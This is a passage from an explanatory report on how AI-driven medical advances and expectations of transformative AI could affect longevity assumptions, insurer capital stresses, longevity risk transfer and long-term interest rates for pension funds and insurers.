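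This second step is much weaker than the first. Much of the 20th-century increase in life expectancy came from preventing deaths in childhood and early adulthood, and few of those deaths remain to prevent. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts US life expectancy at birth at 79.0 years, and people who reach 65 live an average of 19.7 more. If nobody died before 65, life expectancy at birth would therefore be 84.7 years, a gain of only 5.7.

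WTW and Amodei both assume a century of medical progress in a decade, but WTW gets seven extra years of life expectancy at age 65, while Amodei gets about 75 extra years at birth. They differ mainly on what a century of ordinary progress would have achieved. WTW's model continues the gradual decline in death rates, while Amodei assumes that life expectancy would double again, as it did in the past.

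Medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing itself to raise the average lifespan to 150, because cures for particular diseases could not do it. If death rates kept rising exponentially with age, as in the Gompertz pattern, adding 75 years would require death rates more than 99.9% lower at every age. The alternative is to stop death rates from rising with age. People would live 150 years on average if everyone's yearly risk of death stayed for life at about 0.67%, that of an American man in his early fifties.

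Some ageing researchers think medicine can treat the causes of ageing. Shang's essay cites David Sinclair's book *Lifespan* (2019), which describes therapies for causes such as DNA damage and senescent cells (cells that have stopped dividing but release inflammatory substances). Stefanos Orfanos, in one of the Society's prize-winning essays, argues that such therapies would reinforce one another, since clearing senescent cells also reduces inflammation and helps stem cells work. If so, each new therapy would bring a larger gain than the last, whereas the gains from ordinary medicine diminish.

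Nobody has shown that this happens in people. The results Orfanos mentions are early-stage reductions in markers of biological age, which may not mean a lower death rate. Researchers have used neural networks to screen more than 800,000 molecules and found three candidates for removing senescent cells, but Woo says clinical research in the field is still at an early stage. Worrell and Horvat-Gitsels add that even clearing all of these cells might do little to slow ageing.

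Woo defines radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy of three years per decade, a threshold from S. Jay Olshansky's *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024). Even Woo's optimistic forecast is lower, at two years per decade.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

Drug trials offer the most direct evidence so far. As of 18 November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* listed no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, and the FDA expects to decide on it in early 2027. In its two main trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on a placebo. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics simulations as well as machine learning, and its head of research rejects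 the label "first AI-approved drug".

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, fits the label better because generative AI both proposed which protein to block and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. A larger trial, planned for about 320 patients in China, began dosing in September 2026 and should have results in late 2029. An antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI is also in late-stage trials and should have results by early 2029.

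Even if all three drugs succeed, they will barely change national death rates, because psoriasis seldom kills and few people have pulmonary fibrosis. Their results matter more as evidence of whether AI makes drugs more likely to work. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI drugs have done better than others in Phase 1, which tests safety and dosage, but might not keep that advantage in later phases. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug never got past an early trial.

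AI has more room to raise drug approval odds in Phase 2 trials, which first look for signs that a drug works, than in Phase 1. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass Phase 3, so only about 6% pass all three. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 90% and changed nothing else, about 8% would pass all three. Doubling only the Phase 2 rate would raise that share to about 13%.

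Trials also take time that AI can't easily cut. Phase 2 can last two years and Phase 3 up to four. Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. Amodei's argument is weakest for ageing, as he partly concedes, because ageing happens over decades and researchers would need a faster way to tell whether a drug was slowing it.

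The delay between a drug's discovery and its approval gives pension funds only limited protection against the cost of longer lives. If AI found an important drug in 2028 and regulators approved it in 2036, many of today's pensioners would miss part of the benefit, but a member who is 25 now would be 35, with all of retirement still ahead.

### Adoption and the recent slowdown

Life expectancy across the UK has risen relatively slowly over the last 15 years, according to the Office for National Statistics, even though medical science has advanced steadily. In England it did not return to its 2019 level until 2024, and it reached a record high in 2025, according to The King's Fund, a health think tank. WTW points out that some of the easier gains, such as those from the fall in smoking, have already happened, and that the National Health Service faces serious difficulties.

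American life expectancy rose by 0.6 years in 2024, the latest year with figures, but the rise is weak evidence of medical progress. Arias and colleagues attribute 45% of it to fewer accidental deaths, 11% to fewer deaths from COVID-19, and only about 16% to fewer deaths from heart disease and cancer combined. Peik Hong Tan, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, saw no clear evidence in 2025 that AI was lengthening lives, and the 2024 figures provide none either.

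The slowdown is a good reason to doubt that discoveries quickly lengthen lives, but the pace could change if AI produces far more of them. Amodei argues that health systems generally use new treatments once they exist. Several of the Society's essayists, however, expect richer patients to benefit first. If they do, a pension fund's liabilities could rise faster than national life expectancy would suggest, because its better-paid members have the largest pensions.

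### How AI could raise deaths

AI could also push death rates up. WTW mentions job losses, less active lives and wider health inequalities. Shang adds cyberattacks on hospitals that depend on AI, and biased software. In one case from 2019, an algorithm for allocating healthcare underestimated the needs of Black patients. Harms like these would probably build up gradually and offset part of any improvement in death rates, so an actuary could account for them by assuming slower improvement.

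A catastrophe, such as a pandemic engineered with AI's help, would kill many people within a short time, after which death rates might return to normal. If a 65-year-old man's risk of dying doubled for one year, his life expectancy would fall by about 0.3 years. A permanent 10% rise in death rates would reduce it by more than twice as much.

A temporary rise in deaths can look permanent in published life expectancy figures. The standard figure applies a single year's death rates to an entire lifetime, so the 2020 figure assumes that people face the death rates of the first year of COVID-19 at every age. An actuary who built the 2020 drop in life expectancy into long-term assumptions would have set aside too little money for the people who survived.

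Averaging the two kinds of risk can cause a similar error. Suppose a fund sees a 90% chance that AI adds five years to the example pension and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that ends payments after ten years. The pension is worth 20.71 in the first case and 8.98 in the second, so the weighted average is 19.54. A fund that held that amount would be about 6% short in the outcome it thought far more likely. Its surplus in the other outcome would be of little use, since a disaster on that scale would probably also wreck its investments and its sponsor.

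A change in the mortality trend emerges over years, which gives a fund time to raise contributions or adjust benefits. In a catastrophe, by contrast, a life insurer would owe many death claims at once and might have to sell assets in a collapsing market to pay them.

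## How do insurers and pension schemes prepare for a jump in longevity?

Insurers and pension schemes account for forecast falls in death rates when they value the pensions they owe. Insurers must also hold spare capital in case people live longer than forecast, and some pension schemes pay another company to take that risk. Nobody designed these arrangements with AI in mind, and they work far better for two extra years of life than for ten.

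### How an actuary sets the assumption

An actuary starts with a base table, which gives the chance of dying within a year at each age for people like the scheme's members. The actuary then estimates how fast those death rates are falling now and chooses a long-term rate for the decline. If 100 of every 1,000 men aged 85 died last year and 98 of every 1,000 die this year, the mortality improvement is 2%.

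Most UK schemes use a projection model from the Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), a company owned by the actuaries' professional body. The model smooths death records for England and Wales since 1985 to estimate current rates of mortality improvement by age and sex, then blends these into a long-term rate that each user chooses. The CMI uses 1.5% a year in its own illustrations because that value is common, but it doesn't recommend any figure.

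This choice matters most for young members. Leaving aside the blending, a rate of 1.1% a year would make death rates 36% lower in 40 years, when a member who is now 25 reaches 65. A rate of 1.5% would make them 45% lower, and a rate of 3% would make them 70% lower. A 70% fall is roughly what it would take to add ten years to the life expectancy of a 65-year-old American man. An actuary who expected AI to transform medicine could therefore put much of that view into the CMI model by changing this one number.

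The latest edition, CMI_2025, came out in March 2026 and raised life expectancy at 65 by about eight weeks for men and six for women, because death rates in 2025 were the lowest on record, according to CMI (2026). WTW expected this to add about 0.5% to the liabilities of schemes that switched from the previous edition, as reported in Pensions Age's *Updated CMI model to lead to longer life expectancies for most schemes*.

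That was the second increase in a row, after a long run of updates that mostly lowered life expectancy. *Are life expectancies bouncing back*, from LCP, another pensions consultancy, estimates that the two increases together add three to four months, which would add about 1% to the cost of the example pension. Ben Rees, a partner at LCP quoted in McDonald's *Are we about to see a bounce in life expectancies*, warned that adopting the standard version unchanged "could significantly increase liabilities" for many schemes.

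The next edition is due in March 2027. Daneel, Bale and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Outlook for mortality improvements at different ages* that a 2% improvement in mortality during 2026 would raise life expectancy for a man of 65 by about 1.0%, and a 5% improvement would raise it by 2.3%, or roughly six months. Death rates in the first half of 2026 were 2.4% below those of 2025, according to CMI's *England & Wales mortality monitor* (2026). If AI began to save lives on a large scale, annual updates of this size would raise the life expectancy assumed in pension accounts by a few months at a time, unless actuaries also raised the long-term rate of improvement.

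### What the records leave out

Death records can't show the effect of a drug that patients have not yet taken, so a forecast could include an AI-discovered drug's effect early only through someone's judgement about the long-term rate. Even after doctors began prescribing the drug, the CMI model's smoothing would treat part of the initial fall in mortality as random variation.

Forecasters have missed changes in longevity trends in both directions, as the UK Government Actuary's Department describes in *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026). From the 1980s to the 2000s, they repeatedly underestimated how fast death rates would fall, as better prevention and treatment of heart disease lengthened older people's lives. After about 2011, when the easier gains had run out, forecasts became too optimistic. An actuary who extended the latest trend would have been wrong both times. The CMI puts average mortality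 improvements above 2% a year for most of 2002–2011 and at about 0.5% a year in the five-year periods ending in 2015 to 2019.

The department is cautious about radical forecasts for this reason, and because a small change in the assumed rate of mortality improvement can shift the value of the government's roughly £1.3 trillion in public service pension commitments by billions. *Calibrating tomorrow* treats claims of radical life extension, including the suggestion that the first person to live to 1,000 has already been born, as useful for mapping "the outer edges of possibility". The department wants the central assumption to be based on observable evidence and plausible horizons, with scenarios to test what happens if it is wrong. It mentions AI only briefly, as part of improved diagnosis.

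Keeping speculative forecasts out of the central assumption is reasonable, but the official scenarios leave them out as well. The Office for National Statistics assumes a long-term improvement of 1.1% a year, with low and high variants of 0.5% and 1.5% based broadly on historical averages. The high variant matches the rate that the CMI calls commonly used. Part of this overlap makes sense, because pension scheme members are better off than the general population and their death rates have tended to fall faster. Even so, testing a scheme against the official range would not show how a medical breakthrough would affect it. The department itself says the true range of outcomes is probably much wider.

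### The 1-in-200-year stress

Solvency II, the EU's insurance rulebook, sets insurers a harsher test. They must hold enough capital to survive a loss that has a 1-in-200 chance of happening within a year. For longevity, the standard formula assumes that death rates at every age fall immediately and permanently by 20%. The insurer revalues its promises at the lower death rates, and the increase in their value is its capital requirement for longevity. That figure is then adjusted because different risks seldom strike together.

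A 20% cut in death rates adds about 1.7 years to the life expectancy of a 65-year-old American. Rounded up to two years, that gain raises the value of the example pension from 17.66 to 18.91, or 7%.

The 20% figure owes as much to negotiation and custom as to statistics. CEIOPS (2009), the committee of supervisors that preceded EIOPA, proposed 25%. It relied partly on death rates in nine countries, which had fallen by more than 25% on average between 1992 and 2006. A statistical model of future improvements suggested a smaller shock, but CEIOPS gave more weight to the historical data. In a 2004 survey cited by EIOPA (2014), UK insurers' own 1-in-200 assumptions ranged from 5% to 35% and averaged 18%. Insurers that used their own internal models instead of the standard formula had a median of 25%. The final figure came down to 20% partly because of research by the Spanish insurance industry,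 according to *Proposal for the recalibration of mortality and longevity shocks* (2017).

The historical evidence only weakly supported a shock of that size. A 25% fall over 15 years is 1.9% a year, and insurers had expected some of it. For an insurer that had allowed for 1% a year, the unexpected part after 15 years would have equalled a one-off cut of about 13%. The survey evidence was also circular, because supervisors were using insurers' judgements to decide how strictly to test insurers.

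EIOPA retested the number in 2018 with a more systematic method. It fitted two standard mortality models to data from 11 countries since 1985 and simulated 5,000 possible futures for each country with each model. At each age, it found the life expectancy that only one simulation in 200 exceeded, then calculated the immediate cut in death rates that would produce it. For people of about 60, the cut was close to 20%. Younger people needed a larger cut, because they have more years in which the trend can change, but EIOPA kept a single figure for simplicity. Using a single figure seldom matters much today because annuity customers are mostly old, but it would matter for insurers that take on schemes with many younger members, who have the most to gain from AI-driven medicine.

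EIOPA acknowledged that its method leaves out events not in the data, "such as new cures". It treated this as one reason to keep the stress at 20%, but did not estimate how much such events would add.

Most industry criticism has been that the 20% stress is too high. *Assessment of longevity risk under Solvency II*, published before the rules took effect, argued that the stress exceeds the 1-in-200 level. Boumezoued (2020), in *Living forever with Solvency II*, objected that EIOPA simulated whole lifetimes, although the legal standard is based on losses within one year. When Boumezoued let chance affect only the first year's death rates, the stress fell to about 6%. A version based on past fluctuations in death rates gave 9% to 11%, and Boumezoued suggested about 10% as a compromise.

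A one-year test of this kind misses the way AI would probably affect an insurer, though Boumezoued is right about the wording of the law. A successful trial of a drug against ageing could change every forecast within weeks, long before it changed the number of deaths. The 6% calculation leaves out such news because it changes next year's death rates but not the underlying trend. Boumezoued lists errors in the trend, the parameters and the model itself as further risks to explore.

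AI also weakens an argument that British annuity insurers have used to reduce their reserves. Hymans Robertson, a consultancy, calls a cure for cancer the classic example of a longevity shock. Insurers argued that cancer can be cured only once, so after such a shock they would face less longevity risk and should need less capital for later years. EIOPA accepted this argument in a proposal to reduce the risk margin, which insurers hold on top of the best estimate. The argument works for a single lucky discovery, but if AI produced the cure, that would be a sign that more cures were coming, each adding more years than the one before.

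Australia's standard formula uses the same 20% cut, according to the Actuaries Institute's *Longevity risk*. Insurers with internal models can use a larger or smaller cut if their supervisor approves, and could include an AI scenario. Pension schemes fall outside Solvency II and generally hold no capital of this kind. If their members live longer than expected, they rely on the employer to cover the extra cost, unless they have already transferred the risk.

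### Passing the risk to someone else

In a longevity swap, a pension scheme makes a fixed schedule of payments based on how long its members are expected to live, plus a fee. In return, an insurer or reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) pays the members' actual pensions for as long as they live. In a buy-in, the scheme pays a single premium and hands over the investment risk as well. In a buyout, the insurer takes over the pensions entirely. Insurers then pass much of the longevity risk to reinsurers.

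Suppose the fee for a swap is 3% of the fixed payments, or about 0.5 on the example pension. The reinsurer pays out about 1.3 extra if members live two years longer than expected, and about 3 extra if they live five years longer. A reinsurer that expects members to live one year longer than the scheme does would charge a further 3.6%, so the forecast behind the fixed schedule can cost the scheme more than the fee.

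Those forecasts have recently favoured buyers. LCP found that insurers and reinsurers lowered their longevity assumptions by about 3% between 2019 and 2024, then held them steady in 2025. LCP suggests this could be a good time to pass on the risk, before assumptions rise again. It advises schemes on such deals, so it benefits when they go ahead, but its reasoning also applies to AI, because a scheme would pay less for a swap before news that AI will lengthen lives than after it.

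The protection works only if the company that provides it can pay. Pooling many pensioners reduces a reinsurer's risk from individual differences in lifespan, but not its risk from a change that affects everyone. If lifespans in a group of 10,000 have a standard deviation of nine years, chance typically moves the group's average by 9/√10,000 = 0.09 years, or about a month. If a medical advance gives each of them five more years, the average rises by five years however large the group is.

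Investors outside the insurance industry could have taken on some of this shared risk. *Still living with mortality* (2019) reports that experts had expected bonds and other traded contracts linked to death rates to dominate the market, but that buy-ins, buyouts and longevity insurance did so instead. The pensions economist David Blake has warned that this left insurers with a "severe" concentration of longevity risk (Professional Pensions, *Blake warns of dangerous concentration of longevity risk among insurers*).

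Browne's *Longevity risk* reports the industry's reply that reinsurers have a natural hedge because they also sell life insurance. When people live longer, reinsurers pay more in pensions but pay death claims later. The hedge works well only if death rates move together at all ages, because life insurance mostly covers people of working age. But in England and Wales in 2025, death rates were 7% below the 2015–2019 average for people aged 60 to 79 and 2% above it for those aged 20 to 59, according to the CMI. Drugs that slowed ageing would also help older people most, at least at first.

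Insurers' forecasts are also likely to be wrong at the same time, because many of them come from the same model. The IFoA's *Longevity Bulletin Issue 18* (2026) summarises a 2026 CMI survey of insurers and reinsurers, which received 25 responses. Of those that named the edition of the CMI model they would probably use at the end of the year, 60% chose CMI_2025 and about a quarter chose CMI_2024. Insurers set their own long-term rates of mortality improvement, but they take current trends from nearly the same data.

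Guy Coughlan, a pension risk specialist, and Richard Faragher, a biologist who studies ageing, have considered what a much larger jump would do. Their 2026 paper, which Tapper (2026), in *A study of the risk of sudden improvement in longevity (NB CDC)*, summarises, imagines life expectancy at 65 rising by ten years within a decade. They call this unlikely but credible, and a risk to pension plans, insurers and reinsurers all at once. The example pension shows how far it goes beyond the Solvency II stress, if interest rates stay the same:

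| Extra years of pension | Value of the pension | Increase | Multiple of the two-year increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (close to the Solvency II stress) | 18.91 | 7% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 20.71 | 17% | 2.4 |
| 7 (WTW's century of progress in a decade) | 21.84 | 24% | 3.3 |
| 10 (Coughlan and Faragher) | 23.47 | 33% | 4.6 |

Capital sized for a two-year gain in longevity would cover less than a quarter of the cost of a ten-year gain. Reinsurers could also use some of the capital they hold against other risks, but a ten-year gain would probably still cost more than many of them could absorb.

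In the example, the first extra payment falls due only in year 23, so a reinsurer could go on paying pensions for decades while technically insolvent. But Coughlan and Faragher expect financial markets to recognise a breakthrough long before people have lived the extra years. Supervisors would then require new capital at once, and some contracts would require the reinsurer to hand over more collateral. Every reinsurer would be trying to raise money at the same time, from investors who also knew about the breakthrough.

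If a reinsurer failed, the risk would return to the insurer or pension scheme that had paid to transfer it. If they could not bear it, pensioners would have to rely on employers and compensation funds, which may not pay pensions in full. Tapper argues that collective defined-contribution plans, which pool members' savings and set a target pension without guaranteeing it, would cope better because they could pay less each year for longer. This removes the danger of insolvency by making pensioners bear the risk.

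### Weight-loss drugs as a test case

GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, are a recent example of how pension schemes respond to a medical advance that their data don't yet reflect. In August 2025, a survey for Standard Life, a British retirement company, covered 100 trustees of defined-benefit schemes worth more than £100 million. Although the drugs were already in wide use, 69% of the trustees had not yet considered how weight-loss drugs might affect life expectancy and pension payments, and 88% had not yet decided how health innovations in general could affect their scheme's liabilities. Standard Life sells buy-ins, so it benefits if trustees worry about longevity.

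The trustees may not have lost much by waiting. Standard Life cites modelling by the reinsurer Swiss Re in which the drugs reduce death rates by 1.8% to 5.1% over the longer term. That would give a man of 65 between seven weeks and five months of extra life, and raise the cost of the example pension by about 0.5% to 1.4%.

Specialists have thought more about the drugs but disagree on how much to allow for them. In the presentations collected by Daneel and colleagues, Andrew Hunt of the reinsurer Pacific Life Re forecasts only modest improvements for people aged 45 to 65, but hopes that weight-loss drugs will speed them up towards the end of the decade. Dan Ryan of the insurer Just warns that new treatments tend to achieve less than expected, but adds that unexpected successes, such as aspirin and statins, can make up for the disappointments. This is a reason to allow for medical progress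 in general, even when no particular drug deserves much weight.

Actuaries could estimate the effect of GLP-1 drugs early because they knew what the drugs did, who might take them and how many deaths obesity causes, but they lack such information about treatments that AI has yet to discover. Waiting for evidence would also cost more. A scheme that ignored GLP-1 drugs until their effect showed up in the death records might find its liabilities about 1% too low, but if it ignored an AI-driven gain of five years in longevity for as long, the shortfall could reach 17%.

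## Should expectations of transformative AI raise interest rates?

If AI lengthened lives, higher interest rates could offset part of the cost of paying pensions for longer. Under the standard theory, expectations of transformative AI would raise rates, and steeply if investors expected explosive growth. But the theory assumes that the people who buy safe bonds would share in that growth. Rates fall in some newer models where they don't.

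### The Ramsey rule

People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now. Suppose a saver spends c this year and expects to spend c(1 + g) next year. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar of spending is worth 1/c^θ to the saver, where θ measures aversion to uneven spending over time. If spending doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when θ = 1 and a quarter as much when θ = 2.

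A saver who lends one unit gets 1 + r units back next year. Those units are worth less than units today because the saver will be richer, because people are impatient (ρ), and because there is some yearly chance x that humanity will not be around to spend them. The saver breaks even when:

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ / (1 − x)

For small numbers, and with an allowance for uncertainty, this becomes the Ramsey rule:

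r ≈ ρ + θg + x − ½θ²v

The real interest rate equals impatience, plus growth multiplied by aversion to uneven consumption, plus the yearly risk of extinction, minus a term for uncertainty, in which v is the variance of growth.

With impatience of 1%, θ = 1, and no extinction risk or uncertainty, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A yearly extinction risk of 1% would add one percentage point to either rate.

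The uncertainty term lowers the rate because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. It hardly matters in normal times. If growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the term lowers the rate by 0.02 points. But nobody knows what transformative AI would do to growth, and a standard deviation of 20 points would lower the rate by 2 points, or by 8 if θ were 2.

### Growth or extinction

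Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the rule to AI in an online post in January 2023 and developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They consider AI that does what people intend and raises growth to at least 30% a year, and AI that does not do what people intend and causes human extinction. Expecting either outcome raises the rate, through θg for growth and through x for extinction. So investors who disagree about which outcome to expect should still agree that long-term real rates ought to be high.

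Real interest rates never exceeded 5% in the data used in the original post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years or the bond market was badly wrong.

The argument doesn't require ordinary savers to think about AI, because professional investors who expect transformative AI can still move bond prices.

### How rates have followed growth

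To test the link, Chow and colleagues needed real interest rates, which are hard to measure because most bonds make fixed payments that inflation erodes. They used yields on inflation-linked bonds where these existed. For a wider group of 89 countries, they took the yield on ordinary ten-year government bonds and subtracted professional forecasters' expected inflation and an estimate of default risk. They then compared the results with the same forecasters' expectations of growth over ten years.

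Real rates rose when forecasters expected faster growth. Estimates of the rise range from 0.2 to 1 percentage point for each additional point of expected growth and average 0.53, about half the rise the Ramsey rule gives at θ = 1.

The effect is large enough to matter in a fund's accounts even without explosive growth. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI surpassed people at most tasks, compared with 2.5% overall. At the average estimate of how growth affects interest rates, the extra percentage point would raise the real rate from 2% to about 2.5%. The value of the 22-year example pension would fall from 17.66 to 16.77 times the annual payment, and the saving would pay for about a year and a half of extra life.

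The evidence is much weaker for explosive growth. Chow and colleagues' estimates come mainly from small revisions to expected growth. They excluded changes of more than half a percentage point between surveys because the data were noisy at such times, though they report that including them mostly gives similar results. If growth jumped from 2% to 30%, their average estimate would put real rates near 18% rather than 31%, but neither figure has been tested in any country. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates.

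Chow and colleagues also found that high real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They warn that these periods overlap. The American data run from 1999 to 2022, so only about four starting years have a full 20-year record, and those records cover mostly the same years.

Earlier studies often found a modest or even negative link between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that those studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both, and that the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper still finds a positive link at medium-term maturities. The difference makes sense because a central bank that raises short-term rates slows the economy for a year or two. This hides the effect of growth on rates over the longer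 periods that matter most to pension funds and insurers.

### How little a small chance would show

Investors are not certain that transformative AI is coming, and a modest chance of it would move bond yields much less than the 31% figure suggests. Investors buy a bond at one price, so they average what its payment would be worth in each future. That value can't fall below zero, which limits how far a small chance of very high rates can lower the price. Averaging the rates instead would overstate the effect. A 10% chance of a 31% rate and a 90% chance of a 3% rate average 5.8%, a rise of 2.8 points.

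Take a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. Suppose investors see a chance p that transformative AI will arrive before then and make the payment worthless to them. Andrews and Farboodi explain how this could happen: after extinction nobody would be left to spend the money, and in a world of unlimited abundance nobody would need it. The bond's price then falls to (1 − p) times its former level, and its yearly yield rises by:

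−ln(1 − p) / 30

A 10% chance adds 0.35 percentage points, a 30% chance adds 1.2 and a 50% chance adds 2.3. Even a 90% chance adds only 7.7. These figures are illustrative calculations, not published estimates. They assume that AI either makes the payment completely worthless or leaves its value unchanged, so they are upper limits on how much growth or extinction alone could add through this channel.

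Explosive growth would come close to the limit if it started early. At θ = 1, if growth jumped from 2% to 30% after ten years and stayed there, investors would value the payment at less than 1% of what it would otherwise be worth. If the jump came after 25 years, the payment would keep about 30% of its value. A milder change, such as a 10% chance that AI raised real rates by one point for the whole 30 years, would add less than 0.1 points to the yield.

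A rise of 0.35 percentage points is easy to miss. Milliman recorded a larger rise, of 0.41 points, in the discount rate for US company pension plans in July 2026 alone. An institution therefore can't conclude from a calm bond market that investors put the chance of transformative AI at zero, or even below 10%.

A small chance of transformative AI could be easier to detect in interest rates if it were concentrated in a particular period. If investors thought transformative AI had no chance of arriving in the next 20 years and a 10% chance in the following ten, yields on maturities up to 20 years would not change. Only the forward rate for years 20 to 30 would rise, by about 1.05 percentage points. The official curve for European insurers would not show this rise, because beyond 20 years it moves towards a fixed rate.

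### A race to own the machines

Interest rates rise much further in the first of two models in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), mainly because of how income from AI is divided rather than because of growth. The paper assumes that transformative AI replaces all human labour on arrival. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI, and households that own more capital at that moment get a larger share.

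Every household therefore tries to own more capital than the others. Since all of them do it, none gains a larger share, and they have all given up consumption for nothing.

More saving usually lowers interest rates, but here only capital, such as a stake in a company, earns a share of the future AI workforce, while a bond earns none. If capital returned 3% from production and the hope of a larger share was worth another 7% a year, a bond would have to pay about 10% to attract a buyer. As households accumulate capital, its return from production falls, but the bond rate stays high.

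Maresca ran the model with two forecasts of when AI would arrive, one based on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting website Metaculus. Productivity grows 30% a year afterwards. These are the interest rates in the first year, before AI has arrived:

| Forecast | One-year rate, no race | One-year rate, race | 30-year rate, no race | 30-year rate, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
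| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

The columns without a race correspond to Chow and colleagues' growth argument. The 30-year rates in these columns are far above 3% because the forecasts treat transformative AI as likely. Chow and colleagues report that Cotra's median forecast in 2022 was for it to arrive in 2040. Making wealth count for even more in the division of AI labour changes the results less than introducing the race does. In the most extreme version, it raises the one-year rate under the Metaculus forecast from 16.34% to 18.51%.

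The race requires households to save about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca concedes is extreme. Without a race, households in the same model run down their savings for the first 5 to 12 years. The model also fixes the amount of AI labour, so one owner can gain only at another's expense, although companies could presumably build more.

The difference between bonds and capital matters even more. If a household's bonds counted as wealth when AI arrived, they would also earn a share of the gains from AI, and buyers would have no reason to demand a higher rate on them. The extra saving would push interest rates down along with the return on capital.

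### Savers who never share the growth

In Maresca's second model, which changes who buys the safe bonds, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate drops to nearly zero. Blockworks quotes the explanation that people who live on their wages and can't invest in risky assets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". The owners of risky assets get the gains from AI, while the people who hold safe bonds expect to become poorer.

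The Ramsey rule can produce the same result if g stands for the growth that bond buyers expect in their own consumption. Suppose the economy grows 11% a year but bond buyers expect their own spending to shrink by 1% a year. With impatience of 1% and θ = 1, the safe rate is 1% − 1% = 0. This simplifies Maresca's model, but it shows that the safe rate can be zero even when the economy is growing quickly.

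Maresca finds that the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Bond yields fall at every maturity, but only slightly, even when firms adopt AI quickly. Maresca therefore advises caution about inferring AI expectations from long-term yields.

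Chow and colleagues anticipated the problem of inequality in their original post. One of their two replies is that asset prices roughly reflect investors' views in proportion to their wealth. If a small group expected to become very rich, its members would want to spend some of that wealth early, and their borrowing would push rates up. Rates would rise this way only if they borrowed enough. Lenders might refuse shares in AI companies as security, or the owners might be too worried about losing their gains to go into debt. In either case, workers' savings would set the safe rate.

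The second reply is that growth of 30% a year could not happen without benefits across the whole economy. Korinek's model is a theoretical counterexample, because wages in it can collapse despite very fast growth. Even if everyone eventually benefited, savers who feared losing their jobs first would still want to save.

Saving by the rich could also lower interest rates. In a 2026 model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise, AI raises the value of capital, and most of the gains go to wealthy households, which save a larger share as they get richer. Interest rates fall because their extra saving has to attract borrowers. Low rates support high share prices and more investment in AI, which create further gains. As an illustration of the extra saving, if rich households save 50 cents of an extra dollar and others save 10, moving $1 trillion of annual income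 to the rich raises annual saving by $400 billion.

This can happen without anyone becoming poorer. Andrews and Farboodi note that it is compatible with broadly rising consumption, which makes it the more optimistic of the two explanations for falling rates. But rates would not need to fall if the rich spent most of their extra money, or put all of it into new data centres instead of bidding for existing assets.

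### Growth that makes money more useful

Another objection is that everyone will be richer but won't value an extra dollar any less. In January 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quoted Nicholas Decker's argument that economic growth "is not really one thing". Some growth gives people more of what they already buy, and some gives them better or entirely new things. If a dollar will buy something far better in the future, people have a reason to save it.

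Medicine is probably the clearest case. Someone of 50 who expects AI to produce an expensive treatment that adds ten healthy years might save heavily to afford it, even with a rising income. The objection is weaker for better versions of ordinary goods. Statisticians try to treat an improvement in televisions as a fall in their price, and where they succeed, the improvement becomes part of measured growth and the Ramsey rule applies as usual.

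Chow and colleagues accept the point in principle. They cite work by Philip Trammell showing that a steady supply of new goods could keep extra spending valuable however rich people became, so good news about AI would give them no reason to save less. The same would hold if people cared only about their spending relative to everyone else's, because growth that raised everyone's spending equally would leave them no more satisfied. Chow and colleagues reply that faster growth would still raise rates if people cared even partly about their own level of spending, and that a risk of extinction would raise rates in both cases.

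### Do people save less when they fear the end?

If savers who fear extinction put away a little less, borrowers have to offer a higher rate. The extinction half of the argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone borrowing heavily to spend the money beforehand.

A risk of extinction gives savers a reason to want higher interest rates. If there is a 20% chance of extinction before a bond pays out, its buyer gives up certain spending today for a payment that is useful in only 80% of cases, and would want a higher rate in return. One objection is that people who fear extinction should still plan for survival, since money is useful only to survivors, just as a losing card player should assume that the next card can still save the game. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't remove the risk that the bond's payment will be useless. The objection is stronger if wealth improves a person's own chance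 of survival, because fear of extinction is then also a reason to save.

Many people also save for their children. An ordinary risk of death discourages this less than it discourages saving for oneself, because the children can still spend the money. Extinction would kill the children too, so the wish to leave an inheritance would not keep people saving in the same way.

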